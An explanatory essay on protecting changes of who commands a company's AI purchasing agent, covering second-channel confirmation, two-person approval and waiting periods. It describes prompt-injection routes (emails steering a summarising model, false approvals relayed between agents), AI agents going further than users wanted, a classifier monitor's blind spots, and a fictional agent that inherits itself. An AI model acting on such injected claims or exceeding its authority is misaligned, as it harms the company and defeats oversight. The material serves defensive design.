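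CIBA also has an optional "user code", a secret that the user gives to the requesting program so that strangers can't send prompts to the phone. The program must ask for the code each time and never store it. This works at a bank counter but not when software raises a request while Osei is elsewhere. For a handover, limiting how many prompts anyone can send is more practical.

Otsuka and colleagues object that human consent through CIBA cannot keep up with the speed of autonomous agents. This is a serious problem if a person must approve each of an agent's actions. It matters much less for changes of holder, because the invented company has only 200 a year, fewer than one per working day.

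### What the approver needs to see

Osei can make a sensible decision only if his phone shows what he is being asked to approve. If the prompt is just "Approve sign-in request?", he can't tell what the request is for.

| On the screen | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision | Make Byrne finance director in place of Hale |
| The account that will gain control | 40718, opened in 2021 for Byrne in the finance department |
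| What it will be able to do | Approve payments above $10,000, with no upper limit |
| Start | 1 April, 09:00 |
| Origin of the request | Email received on 3 March from outside the company |
| Code | Type the six digits shown on the company's handover page |
| Choices | Approve, refuse, or report as suspicious |

Software should fill in these lines from the role record and the powers table. If a model summarised the announcement instead, an attacker could write an email that makes the model describe the change as "routine directory maintenance". Listing the powers also helps an approver who knows Byrne but has forgotten what the agent lets a finance director do. All of these protections depend on the approver reading the screen.

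CIBA's binding message is too short to hold the details of the change. Both devices display the same message so that the user can tell that the two requests belong together, and the specification's example is "W4SCT". The company would have to send the details in an additional field, which the specification permits.

The approval should also apply only to the details Osei saw. Blackburn and colleagues do this for payments with a digest, a short value that software computes from the whole transaction and which changes if anyone alters a material detail. A digest of Byrne's entry would cover the role, account number, powers and start date. If someone replaced account 40718 with another after Osei approved, the digests would not match and the software would reject the change.

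### What the American guidelines require

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the American standards institute, cover people who log in to government information systems. Their rules on second channels are a useful minimum for the device Osei uses to confirm an appointment, though the guidelines don't deal with appointments themselves.

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* no longer allows a common design in which the user checks that the codes on two devices match and taps "approve". People approve without comparing the codes, and attackers exploit this by sending repeated prompts until the user approves one to make them stop. The user must now transfer the code from one channel to the other. Picking it from a short list isn't enough, since people can guess.

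CIBA's binding message relies on the same visual comparison. A company that uses CIBA can still meet the newer standard, because the login service decides how to authenticate the user. It could require Osei to read the six-digit code from the handover page on his laptop and type it into his phone.

The code must have at least six random digits, work only once and expire within 10 minutes. Ten minutes is short for someone who spends the day in meetings, so the company could send Osei an ordinary notice first and generate the code only when he opens the page. This would also give an attacker fewer chances to catch him when he isn't paying full attention.

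NIST doesn't allow email as the second channel. It allows text messages and phone calls, with restrictions, and advises checking first for warning signs such as a recent SIM change or a number moved to another phone company. Both channels can end on the same device if it doesn't leak information between them without the user's participation. In principle, Osei could therefore receive the announcement and confirm it on one phone, but separate devices are safer because malicious software on a shared device could control both channels.

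NIST states that out-of-band authentication, its term for a check through a second channel, is not phishing-resistant, so even a compliant system is vulnerable. An attacker can build a copy of the handover page, start a real request and show Osei the real code. He would then enter it on his phone as instructed. The details shown on his phone are the remaining defence, and they help only if they come from the company's records.

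### What payment fraud shows about call-backs

Companies' experience with separate-channel checks comes mostly from payments. In business email compromise, a criminal uses a hacked or imitated email account to get someone to transfer money, often by claiming that a supplier has new bank details. The false bank details resemble a faked appointment because a message changes who benefits from an instruction that employees already follow.

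The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud caused larger total losses. For 2024, Nacha's *FBI’s IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025) gives 21,442 complaints and close to $2.8 billion in losses. Complaints rose by about 15% and losses by roughly 9%, though some of the rise could be due to more victims reporting.

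The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) recommends verifying requests to change account information through a secondary channel, two-factor authentication or both. An older FBI advice page with the same title suggests checking payment requests in person or by phone, and verifying any change in account number or payment procedures "with the person making the request". This advice could mislead someone checking an appointment, because the person making the request may be the impostor. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* adds the necessary condition that the phone number or email address used must never come from the message itself. For a change of holder, the call should also go to the appointing authority, not the newcomer.

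The FBI's totals measure the size of the problem, but they don't show whether call-backs work because they don't compare companies that call back with companies that don't. They may also omit attempts that a phone call stopped early, because no one filed a complaint. Calling back is sensible advice given how the fraud works, but we can't tell from that what share of frauds it prevents.

The invented company can still work out how effective the check must be to pay for itself. If each confirmation costs $25 in staff time and delays a genuine holder by two hours, at $50 an hour, confirming all 200 changes costs about $25,000 a year. Expected fraud losses are $400,000, so the check must stop more than about 6% of them. If only 0.1% of changes are fraudulent, expected losses fall to $40,000 and the check must stop about 62%. I expect a well-run call-back to manage that against a forged email,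 but the figures here don't demonstrate it.

### A number on file that reaches someone else

An attacker can take over a contact route that is on file. In January 2024 a false announcement about Bitcoin funds appeared on the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The account was linked to the correct phone number, but according to American prosecutors, a man had used a forged identity card in a phone shop to get a SIM card for that number, then passed the security codes he received to his accomplices. He later pleaded guilty. The FBI counts 971 complaints of this method, known as SIM swapping, in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million. Among reported crimes, it is much rarer than email compromise.

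An attacker inside the invented company's systems could redirect the call-back without involving a phone shop. They could replace Osei's number in the contact list in February and announce the new finance director in March. The false number would then have been on file before the announcement, so the call-back would use it.

NIST treats changing a registered phone number as adding a new means of logging in. The user must first authenticate by an existing means, and the service must send a notice independently of the change. The company should apply both rules to changes in its contact list, and send the notice to both the old and new numbers. If a board member's contact route has changed recently, the handover software should confirm an appointment through another board member's route instead.

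### A help desk that replaces the approver's login

Confirmation through Osei's registered phone is only as secure as the procedure for replacing that phone. In a lawsuit filed in 2025, the cleaning-products company Clorox alleges that an attacker phoned its outsourced help desk in 2023, claimed to be an employee and got the staff to reset passwords and multi-factor authentication without verifying the caller. The alleged method requires no technical skill. Clorox puts its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant, which ran the help desk, disputes responsibility and says Clorox hired it for a narrow set of services.

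CIBA could help by letting the help desk send a prompt to the caller's registered phone. However, an impostor could claim that the phone is lost, and the help desk couldn't easily tell this from a genuine caller's report of a lost phone. The company therefore needs to agree on a recovery procedure in advance.

NIST recognises four methods of account recovery: a code the user saved earlier, a code sent to an address on file, a code sent to a trusted associate the user chose, and a repeat of the original identity check. For accounts with the strongest login and the strictest original identity check, recovery requires a biometric comparison with the sample collected in person during that check. NIST allows email for sending recovery codes but not for out-of-band authentication, so a company that offers every permitted option may make recovery less secure than login.

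Services must notify the user of every account recovery and include instructions for anyone who didn't request it. They must support at least two notification addresses per account. If the only electronic address on file is the one that received the recovery code, they must also send the notice by post. Otherwise an attacker who had taken over that address would receive both the code and the warning.

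Osei can confirm who commands the agent, so resetting his login should require the same care as changing who holds a high-risk role. The help desk could require him to appear in person, or have a second board member vouch for him through that member's own registered device. Reporting a lost phone should stay easy. NIST asks for only one authentication factor for such a report, and considers it usually worse to leave a compromised login active than to disable one by mistake.

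### A cloned voice or face

In early 2024, someone posing as the chief financial officer of the engineering firm Arup, based in Britain, messaged an employee in Hong Kong to ask for a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video conference with fake versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million.

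The attackers had supplied the video conference, so it was not a separate channel, although the different medium made it feel like one. If the employee had called the chief financial officer's number on file, the call would probably have exposed the fraud, however good the imitation was, because the attackers would have had to control that number too. The check should therefore depend on who places the call and where the number came from, not on whether the voice sounds right.

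More recent figures link AI to many kinds of fraud, but to only a small recorded share of losses from email compromise. The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million. SOCRadar, a security company, uses the same FBI report to put losses from AI-related email compromise at more than $30 million, about 1% of all losses from that crime. The true share may well be higher, because a victim of a good imitation may not know that AI was involved. Still, most thieves seem to manage with ordinary deception, so enforcing call-backs is a higher priority than buying a deepfake detector.

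### Approvals passed on by another agent

Agents increasingly learn of decisions from other agents. Suppose Osei's scheduling agent tells the purchasing agent that Osei has confirmed Byrne. The scheduling agent may have misread a calendar entry, or an attacker may have planted the claim in an email that the scheduling agent summarised.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, its published guidance for Claude, says that if an agent relays an approval it had no authority to give itself, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved. Authority to approve can't expand as it passes down a chain of agents. Claude should check consequential approvals against other information, especially before harmful or irreversible actions, and be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority.

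OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by their source. In its 2025 versions, instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs have no authority by default, but someone with authority can delegate it to them. A message from another agent often reaches a model as tool output, so this default would usually lead to the same result as Anthropic's rule.

Both rules work in a simple case where the scheduling agent tells the purchasing agent that the finance director has approved a $14,000 payment. The purchasing agent treats this as a report of approval and asks the finance director directly to confirm it.

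They are less reliable if the scheduling agent instead reports that the board has appointed Byrne and that she uses account 51902, which belongs to an attacker. When account 51902 approves the $14,000 the next day, no agent relays the approval, so a model could follow the rule on relayed approvals and still pay. The forged board minutes worked in the newsroom for the same reason. The remedy is to treat the appointment itself as an approval that only the board can give. The scheduling agent's message is then a report of the board's approval, and the software has to confirm it with Osei.

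A genuine delegation can go wrong too. Byrne might let her assistant agent approve invoices of up to $12,000 on her behalf. Otsuka and colleagues describe the principle that each step of delegation must narrow the permitted actions. Under this principle, the assistant can't approve the $14,000 payment or pass on a higher limit to another agent. They also call the lack of a deployed standard for verifying chains of several delegations a central gap. Until such a standard exists, the company would do better to keep these chains short and have the payment system look up each limit itself.

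The purchasing agent needs only the result of the confirmation, which its software can read in the role record. The scheduling agent therefore doesn't need to forward the signed ID token that CIBA produced when Osei approved. An ID token is meant for the program that requested it, and the access token that comes with it can let whoever holds it act with the permissions it carries. Forwarding the tokens would spread those permissions to agents that don't need them.

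## Requiring two people to approve a reassignment

A confirmation request can reach the right person and still get the wrong answer. Osei might approve it in a hurry between meetings, believe a well-prepared lie about Hale's successor, or take a bribe. Requiring two people to approve protects the company if any one of them fails. In the invented company, this rule covers the 20 changes a year that involve high-risk roles, such as finance director.

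NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes two-person approval as control AC-3(2), "dual authorization". Each organisation decides which commands need it, and the system carries them out only after two authorised people approve. NIST presents the control as protection against insider threats. It advises organisations to consider rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and to weigh the danger of delay when public safety requires an immediate response. The control doesn't specify whether the person who proposes a change may also approve it, or how long an approval lasts, so a company could follow its wording and still leave the second approval worthless.

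### Who may approve

An approver needs authority over the appointment and some way of knowing whether it is genuine. The board appoints the finance director, so the company lists the board's five directors as approvers. Osei and another director, Marsh, attended the meeting where the board chose Byrne, so each can check the request against their own memory. By approving the request, they confirm that the vote took place and that the new entry in the role record matches it, but their approval doesn't replace the vote. The head of the warehouse would be a less suitable approver because they could check the request only against the announcement.

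Byrne can't be one of the two approvers. If the appointment is fake, the person using her account may be the attacker, who would then need only one more approval. People who would report to Byrne are also poor approvers, because they have a reason not to offend their next manager. Hospitals have a similar problem when two nurses must check a medicine. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, reports that junior nurses hesitated to ask senior colleagues for a check because they feared annoying them or seeming to question their expertise.

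The proposer doesn't count as one of the two approvers either. They have already decided that the change is right, so their approval adds no scrutiny. If it counted, an attacker who took over the proposer's account would have to fool only one more person. CMS, the agency that runs the American Medicare programme, applies the same principle to its computer systems, where a user who enters transactions should not also be able to review and approve all of them. In the invented company, the secretary normally submits the entry. If Osei submits it himself, two other directors must approve.

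Hale can object but has no vote, because a retiring finance director with a vote could help to install a friend, and a dismissed one could do more harm. A company with a sole director has to find its second approver outside the company, such as its accountant.

### How many approvals, and from how many people

If the company named only Osei and Marsh, a handover would stall whenever either of them was ill. Suppose each approver is reachable on 90% of days, independently of the others. Two named approvers would then both be reachable on 81% of days, while at least two from a list of three would be reachable on 97%.

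A longer list of approvers can also help an attacker. Suppose each approver independently approves a bad change 20% of the time, and the software keeps asking until two people approve. With two people on the list, a bad change gets through 4% of the time. With three, it gets through 10% of the time, and with five, 26%, because the attacker still needs only two mistakes but has more people to try.

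The remedy is to let one refusal stop the request and send it to the security desk. A bad change then succeeds only if the first two people who answer both approve it, which happens 4% of the time however long the list is. If someone doesn't answer, the software can ask another director. However, one mistaken refusal holds up a genuine handover until somebody sorts it out.

The software should also choose the approvers at random. If two of the five directors are dishonest and the proposer can pick who approves, an accomplice can send every request to those two. A random draw selects that pair one time in ten. That chance rises if the two can wait for a week when their colleagues are away, so the security desk should be told about directors who don't respond as well as those who refuse.

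On the same assumptions, requiring three approvals would cut the 4% to 0.8%, but each extra person adds delay. A third approval makes sense for very few roles, such as one that can switch off all the company's agents.

### Expiry and changes to the list of approvers

An approval reflects what the approver knew when they gave it. If Osei approves Byrne in March and the company discovers in April that Byrne invented a qualification, Marsh should not be able to complete the appointment in May by relying on Osei's old approval. Each approval therefore expires after 72 hours if the other has not arrived, and both directors must start again. An approval also lapses if the approver leaves the board. Either director can withdraw their approval until the change takes effect.

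An attacker who can't get two directors to approve a false appointment may instead try to add accomplices to the list of approvers, replace a director's registered phone or reduce the required number of approvals from two to one. Each of these changes needs at least as much protection as the appointment itself. Two existing approvers must agree, the person joining the list has no vote, and everyone on the list receives a notice. Similarly, NIST's mandatory access control, AC-3(3), bars people who have access to information from granting their privileges to others or changing the rules that govern access, unless the organisation explicitly exempts them.

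A rule that lets "any two directors" approve a reassignment identifies approvers by role, so a faked appointment to the board would create a false approver. The company can prevent this by listing approvers by account number or by treating every board seat as a high-risk role.

Suspending an approver should be as quick as suspending Hale, but it must never reduce the number of approvals required. Otherwise an attacker could report one director after another until a single accomplice's approval was enough. If fewer than two approvers remain, appointments stop until the full board meets and restores the list of approvers.

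### How much the second approval adds

Let *p* be the probability that one approver misses a bad change, meaning that they approve it. If Osei and Marsh make their mistakes independently, both miss it with probability *p*². In practice, whatever misleads Osei, such as a skilful forgery or a rushed Friday afternoon, may also mislead Marsh. The correlation *r* measures this tendency. It is 0 when their mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always succeed or fail together. The probability that both miss a bad change is then

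*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The added term is the covariance between the two approvers' errors. Each approver either misses a bad change or catches it, so the variance of each one's errors is *p*(1 − *p*), and the covariance is that variance times the correlation. If careful approvers each miss 20% of bad changes and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both miss a bad change is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%.

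| Approvers | One alone catches | Two catch, *r* = 0 | Two catch, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (*p* = 0.2) | 80% | 96% | 88% |
| Habitual (*p* = 0.864) | 14% | 25% | 19% |

Rearranging the formula shows that the additional approver raises the catch rate by (1 − *r*) · *p*(1 − *p*). A correlation of 0.5 halves the benefit, and a correlation of 1 removes it. For careful approvers, the gain is at most 16 percentage points. Replacing one habitual approver with a careful one raises the catch rate by 66 points. Eleven habitual approvers with independent errors would be needed to match one careful approver.

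In the running example, suppose both of the year's expected frauds target high-risk roles, which puts $400,000 at risk. Adding a second careful approver to the first saves $64,000 a year if their errors are independent, and $32,000 if the correlation is 0.5. Replacing a single habitual approver with a careful one saves about $266,000. The company should make sure its existing approvers pay attention before adding more.

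The formula covers mistakes but not collusion. It also treats *p* and *r* as fixed, but an attacker who prepares a separate story for each director is trying to raise both. It does not cover a real appointment that someone obtained by deceiving the whole board.

### How often approvers catch a dangerous request

The miss rate for habitual approvers comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a programming agent that, in its manual mode, asks the user's permission before running commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it had no harmful effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early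 in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If two approvers' errors were independent, they would catch 31% of bad requests at the early rate and 10% at the late one.

Anthropic was arguing for its own automated check, a classifier that takes over most of these approvals and blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' 13.6% shows how weak a compulsory approval can become, but it is not an estimate for company directors, because the testers were judging code in a test environment where a mistake did not damage their own work.

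According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan describes a whole piece of work in words, and the user probably has an opinion about it. A request to make Byrne finance director is similar. Each director would see at most 20 such requests a year, and the screen can show who gains which powers. These are reasons to expect the directors to do better than 13.6%.

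However, the contrast doesn't prove that directors would be careful. Users also reject sound plans because they want something different, so 39% isn't a detection rate. The testers let about 83% of the dangerous commands through even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. A clear description and a personal stake in the result may matter more than rarity. The 20% miss rate for careful approvers is only an assumption. The company could measure its own rate by occasionally sending the directors a false appointment, but with five tests a year it would need several years to tell a 20% miss rate from a 40% one.

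The study's counts also give a measured correlation between the testers' errors and the classifier's. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed, and 110 got past both. The correlation is about 0.09, so the errors were almost independent. But independent errors help little when one of the two checkers catches so few commands alone, so adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

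### What hospitals learned from double-checking

The best evidence on whether two people check better than one comes from medicine, where many hospitals require two nurses to verify a drug and its dose before giving it to a patient. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review, found 13 studies, of which only three were of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking affected harm to patients.

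Westbrook (2026) argues in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* for ending mandatory double-checks, and is leading a campaign to do so. Her team observed 298 nurses giving more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital, where the policy required independent double-checks for nearly 70% of doses. The nurses checked independently in 1% of those cases. In 93%, they shared information during the check; for example, one nurse might tell the other which drug to expect. These checks were not associated with fewer or less serious errors.

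The result was different for doses that the policy didn't require nurses to double-check. They made 29 errors per 100 doses when they chose to double-check and 37 when they didn't. Nurses who ask for a check may differ from those who don't, so the check may not have caused the lower error rate. The result is still consistent with the idea that a check works better when someone wants to know the answer.

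People can satisfy a two-signature rule without checking carefully. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's units, found that nurses had adopted shared checks to satisfy such a rule, and calls the process "performative at best". One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors occurred before the double-check, and all of them reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the faulty step but missed the mistake, so a longer checklist would not have helped.

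Westbrook's team also tested pairs that did check independently. In a randomised simulation with 82 nurses, pairs caught 78% of planted errors and nurses working alone caught 66%. The formula predicts that pairs would catch 89% if their mistakes were unrelated. The observed 78% implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their mistakes, the same as in the less favourable column of the table.

Part of that shortfall may be due to reduced effort, which the formula leaves out because it assumes that people are equally careful alone and in pairs. Westbrook emphasises that individual nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when they worked in pairs, and attributes this to social loafing, the tendency to try less hard at a shared task. Pairs together still caught more errors than one nurse did, but only experienced nurses benefited. Those with less than five years' experience caught 67% of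 errors in pairs and 73% alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Westbrook also cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase. That suggests the old checks had little effect in that unit, but it doesn't show how a well-designed check would have performed.

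How work is organised seems to matter more than instructions to be careful. Zhao and colleagues describe a Malaysian newborn unit that retrained its nurses and introduced a standard procedure, but double-checks of dose calculations then fell from 79% to 5%. The unit's researchers attributed this mainly to the difficulty of finding a free colleague. An American imaging service made the check part of the pause that already preceded each procedure. The share of infusion pumps verified by two people rose from zero to 90%, and the checks caught four programming errors before they reached a patient.

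To keep checks independent, Zhao and colleagues recommend that the checking nurse work from the original order and not see the other person's result until afterwards. They also advise hospitals to require such checks only in higher-risk situations. In the invented company, the software should contact Marsh directly, so that Osei doesn't forward her the request with a note that it looks fine. Her screen should not show whether he has approved. She should open the signed board minutes herself and type the new finance director's name before the screen displays Byrne's name.

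The hospital evidence applies only partly to appointments. Nurses repeat these checks many times a day, mostly to catch honest mistakes, while the directors handle a few appointments a year and may face someone trying to deceive them. The directors also have an advantage because they attended the meeting where the board made the decision.

### Why two AI agents are not two approvers

A company might let an AI agent give one or both approvals to save its directors' time, but results from the shop in Anthropic's office are a reason for caution. Seymour Cash, an AI agent there, supervised another agent, Claudius, that ran on the same underlying model. Anthropic reports that Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but authorised about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80% after Seymour arrived, but refunds, which give up all the revenue from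 a sale, tripled.

The two agents also made the same mistake. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another staff member told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Anthropic attributes the shared blind spots to the shared model, but the trial did not compare Seymour with a supervisor that ran on a different model. The ratio of eight to one is not an error rate, because some of the requests may have deserved approval.

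Using models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

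The 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it is different from the *r* in the formula, which depends on how often they are wrong on the same question. If the only options are "approve" and "refuse", two models that miss a bad change necessarily give the same wrong answer. Still, Kim and colleagues give a reason to suspect that models share some misconceptions, in which case a forgery that fools one is more likely to fool another.

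Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote rejects the correct answer when only one model gives it. If any single refusal could stop an appointment, one correct model would be enough to stop a wrongful one, but a panel of 15 would probably also block many genuine handovers.

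Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the user's request as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. This weakness matters even more for appointments, where forged board minutes could cause the same mistake because they look like consent from the people entitled to give it.

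Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from the classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also withholds the outputs of the agent's tools. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse at catching unauthorised actions. A company could use a similar classifier to hold up suspicious appointments until a person has looked at them, but the classifier's approval should not count as one of the two required.

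### Valid signatures on a false description

Cryptocurrency businesses use a strict form of this control called a multi-signature wallet. Releasing money from the wallet, or changing who controls the wallet, requires a set number of people to sign with separate cryptographic keys. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from such a wallet at the exchange Bybit by altering the code behind the web page where staff reviewed transfers. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. More signers would have helped only if one of them had checked the transaction somewhere other than on that page.

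In April 2026 attackers reportedly took more than $250 million from Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency trading platform. They appear to have obtained the signatures they needed from people who did not understand what they were authorising. The attackers kept these approvals until they were ready, then used them to take over the platform's administrative powers.

In both cases, the signers' shared false belief about what they were signing mattered more than the number of signatures. When every approver relies on the same false information, *p* and *r* are both close to 1, and under the formula another approver adds almost no benefit. The same could happen in the invented company if Osei and Marsh relied on the same handover page. An attacker who controlled the page could show them Byrne's account, 40718, while submitting account 51902 for approval.

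The two directors should therefore get the account number from different places. Osei's phone can display it from the pending entry in the role record. Marsh can call the personnel officer who checked Byrne's identity, using the phone number on file, and type in the account number the officer reads out. The software activates the entry only if the two account numbers match. The 72-hour limit also leaves an attacker little time to collect approvals for later use, provided the software checks the limit when the change takes effect and not only when the directors sign.

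## Setting a waiting period before authority passes

Osei and Marsh can both approve a false appointment. A waiting period gives other people a last chance to notice before the purchasing agent starts obeying the new finance director. If nobody questions a forged appointment, it still takes effect when the wait ends, and the company has been held up for no benefit.

During the waiting period, people who would recognise a false appointment must hear about it and have an easy way to stop it. An attacker must not be able to shorten the wait.

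### Telling people who would know

Notice should go mainly to people who haven't approved the change, because the approvers, Osei and Marsh, already believe it. In the invented company, that means Hale, the other three directors, the personnel office and a few people in the finance department. The finance staff can't serve as approvers, but they would quickly recognize that a report of Hale's retirement was false. The software should keep their objections confidential so that they needn't worry about offending their next manager.

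Each notice gives the new holder's name and account number, the start date, the end of the waiting period and instructions for objecting. It goes to contact details already on file. If Hale's notice bounces, the waiting period shouldn't start until another notice reaches her.

Objecting should be easier than approving, because a false alarm, like a mistaken suspension, does little harm compared with a successful fraud. A tap on the notice or a call to the security desk pauses the change until the board answers, and the objector doesn't have to prove anything.

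A waiting period lets the change go ahead if nobody replies, whereas separate-channel confirmation requires an explicit yes. A waiting period is therefore safe only in addition to the board's confirmation.

### When the holder has to object to her own removal

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* imagines an Ethereum standard from 2035 that passes a blockchain agent to an heir when its owner dies. In its story, attackers buy three false statements that a living woman has died. The registry declares her dead on Tuesday, her agents have a new owner by Wednesday, and she finds out on Thursday. The standard's fictional designers respond by delaying transfers and adding a challenge window, during which the owner can void the declaration by proving she is alive. In her case, the window would have helped only if it had lasted until Thursday or she had heard sooner.

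Hale can disprove a false report of her death by showing that she is alive, but only the board can confirm that it has not dismissed her. She may also miss the notice, particularly if the attacker announces her retirement as she boards a long flight, so other people need to receive it too.

In the paper's final attack, an agent invents a human owner, files correct paperwork naming an heir, and in effect inherits itself when its real owner dies. The challenge window fails because nobody is left who would object. This is design fiction, so it can illustrate how a challenge window might fail but not how often one would work. The paper also cites a real proposal with a similar delay, ERC-7878, under which an owner's digital tokens pass to an heir only after a public death notice and a moratorium.

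### A delayed transfer in working code

OpenZeppelin publishes ready-made code for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Many of these contracts have an administrator account that can grant and remove other roles. OpenZeppelin's *Access Control* documents an extension that lets only one account hold the administrator role at a time and transfers the role as follows.

1. **Propose.** The sitting administrator names the successor's account. The contract adds the delay, three days in the documentation's example, to the current time and stores the result. It also publishes an event, so anyone watching the contract can see the proposal.
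2. **Wait.** The sitting administrator keeps the role and all its powers, and the successor has none of them yet.
3. **Accept.** Once the delay has passed, the successor must accept the role from the named account. The contract refuses an early acceptance or one from any other account. It then removes the old administrator and installs the new one in a single operation.
4. **Cancel.** The sitting administrator can cancel at any time before acceptance, even after the delay has passed. Naming a different successor also cancels the pending transfer and starts a new wait.

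Without acceptance, an administrator who mistyped an address could give the role to an account that nobody controls. The contract's ordinary commands for granting and revoking roles don't work on the administrator role, so nobody can use them to avoid the delay.

An attacker who controlled the administrator's account might try to cut the delay to almost nothing before starting a transfer. OpenZeppelin's source code prevents this by delaying the cut itself. A reduction from *D* days to *n* days takes effect only after *D* − *n* days. A transfer started at that point takes another *n* days, so the total is

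(*D* − *n*) + *n* = *D*

If the delay is cut from 10 days to three, the change takes effect after seven days, and a transfer started then takes three more. An attacker who shortens the delay first therefore still waits 10 days, as under the old delay. A transfer already under way keeps its original date.

An increase in the delay also has to wait before it takes effect, for the length of the new delay or five days, whichever is shorter. This leaves time to correct mistakes. For example, an administrator who entered three days in milliseconds when the contract expected seconds would set a delay of more than eight years.

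These safeguards help only if someone is monitoring pending changes. If an attacker schedules a cut in the waiting period from 10 days to zero and nobody notices during those 10 days, the attacker can then transfer the role almost at once. A change to the waiting period therefore needs the same notices as a change of holder.

### Adapting the transfer to the purchasing agent

The invented company can keep the sequence but should change who controls each step.

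| Step | OpenZeppelin's contract | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The sitting administrator names a successor | The company secretary enters the board's choice; Hale doesn't choose |
| Wait | The contract stores the earliest time of transfer | The role record stores it, and the payment system refuses Byrne's approvals until then |
| Accept | The successor accepts from the named account | Byrne accepts from account 40718, which shows that she can use it |
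| Cancel | Only the sitting administrator | Anyone who received the notice can pause the change; the board can cancel it |
| Shorten the delay | Takes effect after the difference between the old and new delays | The same, with two approvals and notice to everyone concerned |

The company's most important change is to let people other than Hale object to a transfer and to leave the decision to the board. This avoids a deadlock that can occur in OpenZeppelin's contract, where only the administrator's account can cancel a transfer, and that is the account a thief would most want to steal. If a thief copies the administrator's key, the real administrator can cancel the thief's transfer, but the thief can also cancel any attempt to move the role to a safe account. If the real administrator has lost the key, only the thief can cancel. Meanwhile, the thief can use the role's existing powers.

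OpenZeppelin also makes an administrator wait before giving up the role without a successor, because an empty role would leave the contract with no way to appoint a new administrator. The company, by contrast, can suspend Hale at once because its board can fill the post later.

The contract sets no deadline for acceptance, so a forgotten transfer can still go through a year later. In the company, an unaccepted appointment should lapse after a few days. The directors' approvals already expire after 72 hours, so when a handover is announced weeks ahead, the directors should approve it near the end of the waiting period. By then they can also see whether anyone has objected.

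### Calculating the best length

A longer wait catches more frauds but costs more. Let *T* be its length in hours and *d* the average time before somebody notices a false appointment and stops it. The other quantities are the probability *p* that a change is fraudulent, the loss *L* from a successful fraud, and the cost *c* of each hour that a new holder waits. If discovery is equally likely in every hour, a fraud survives the wait with probability e^(−*T*/*d*). The expected cost of one change is then

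*pL* · e^(−*T*/*d*) + *cT*

Waiting slightly longer costs *c* per hour and saves (*pL*/*d*) · e^(−*T*/*d*) per hour. The saving shrinks as the wait goes on, because more of the frauds have already come to light. The best wait ends when the saving has fallen to *c*, which gives

*T* = *d* · ln(*pL*/(*cd*))

This holds if *pL* is greater than *cd*. Otherwise even the first moments of waiting do more harm than they prevent, and the best wait is zero.

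In the running example, *pL* is 1% of $200,000, or $2,000, and *c* is $50 an hour. If discovery takes 12 hours on average, waiting initially saves about $167 an hour, and the best waiting period is about 14 hours. If nobody receives a notice and discovery takes 48 hours on average, waiting initially saves about $42 an hour, which is less than *c*, so any wait loses the company money.

| Average time to discovery | Best wait | Frauds stopped | Expected cost per change |
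|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.7 hours | 97.5% | $234 |
| 4 hours | 9.2 hours | 90% | $661 |
| 12 hours | 14.4 hours | 70% | $1,322 |
| 24 hours | 12.3 hours | 40% | $1,813 |
| 48 hours | None | 0% | $2,000 |

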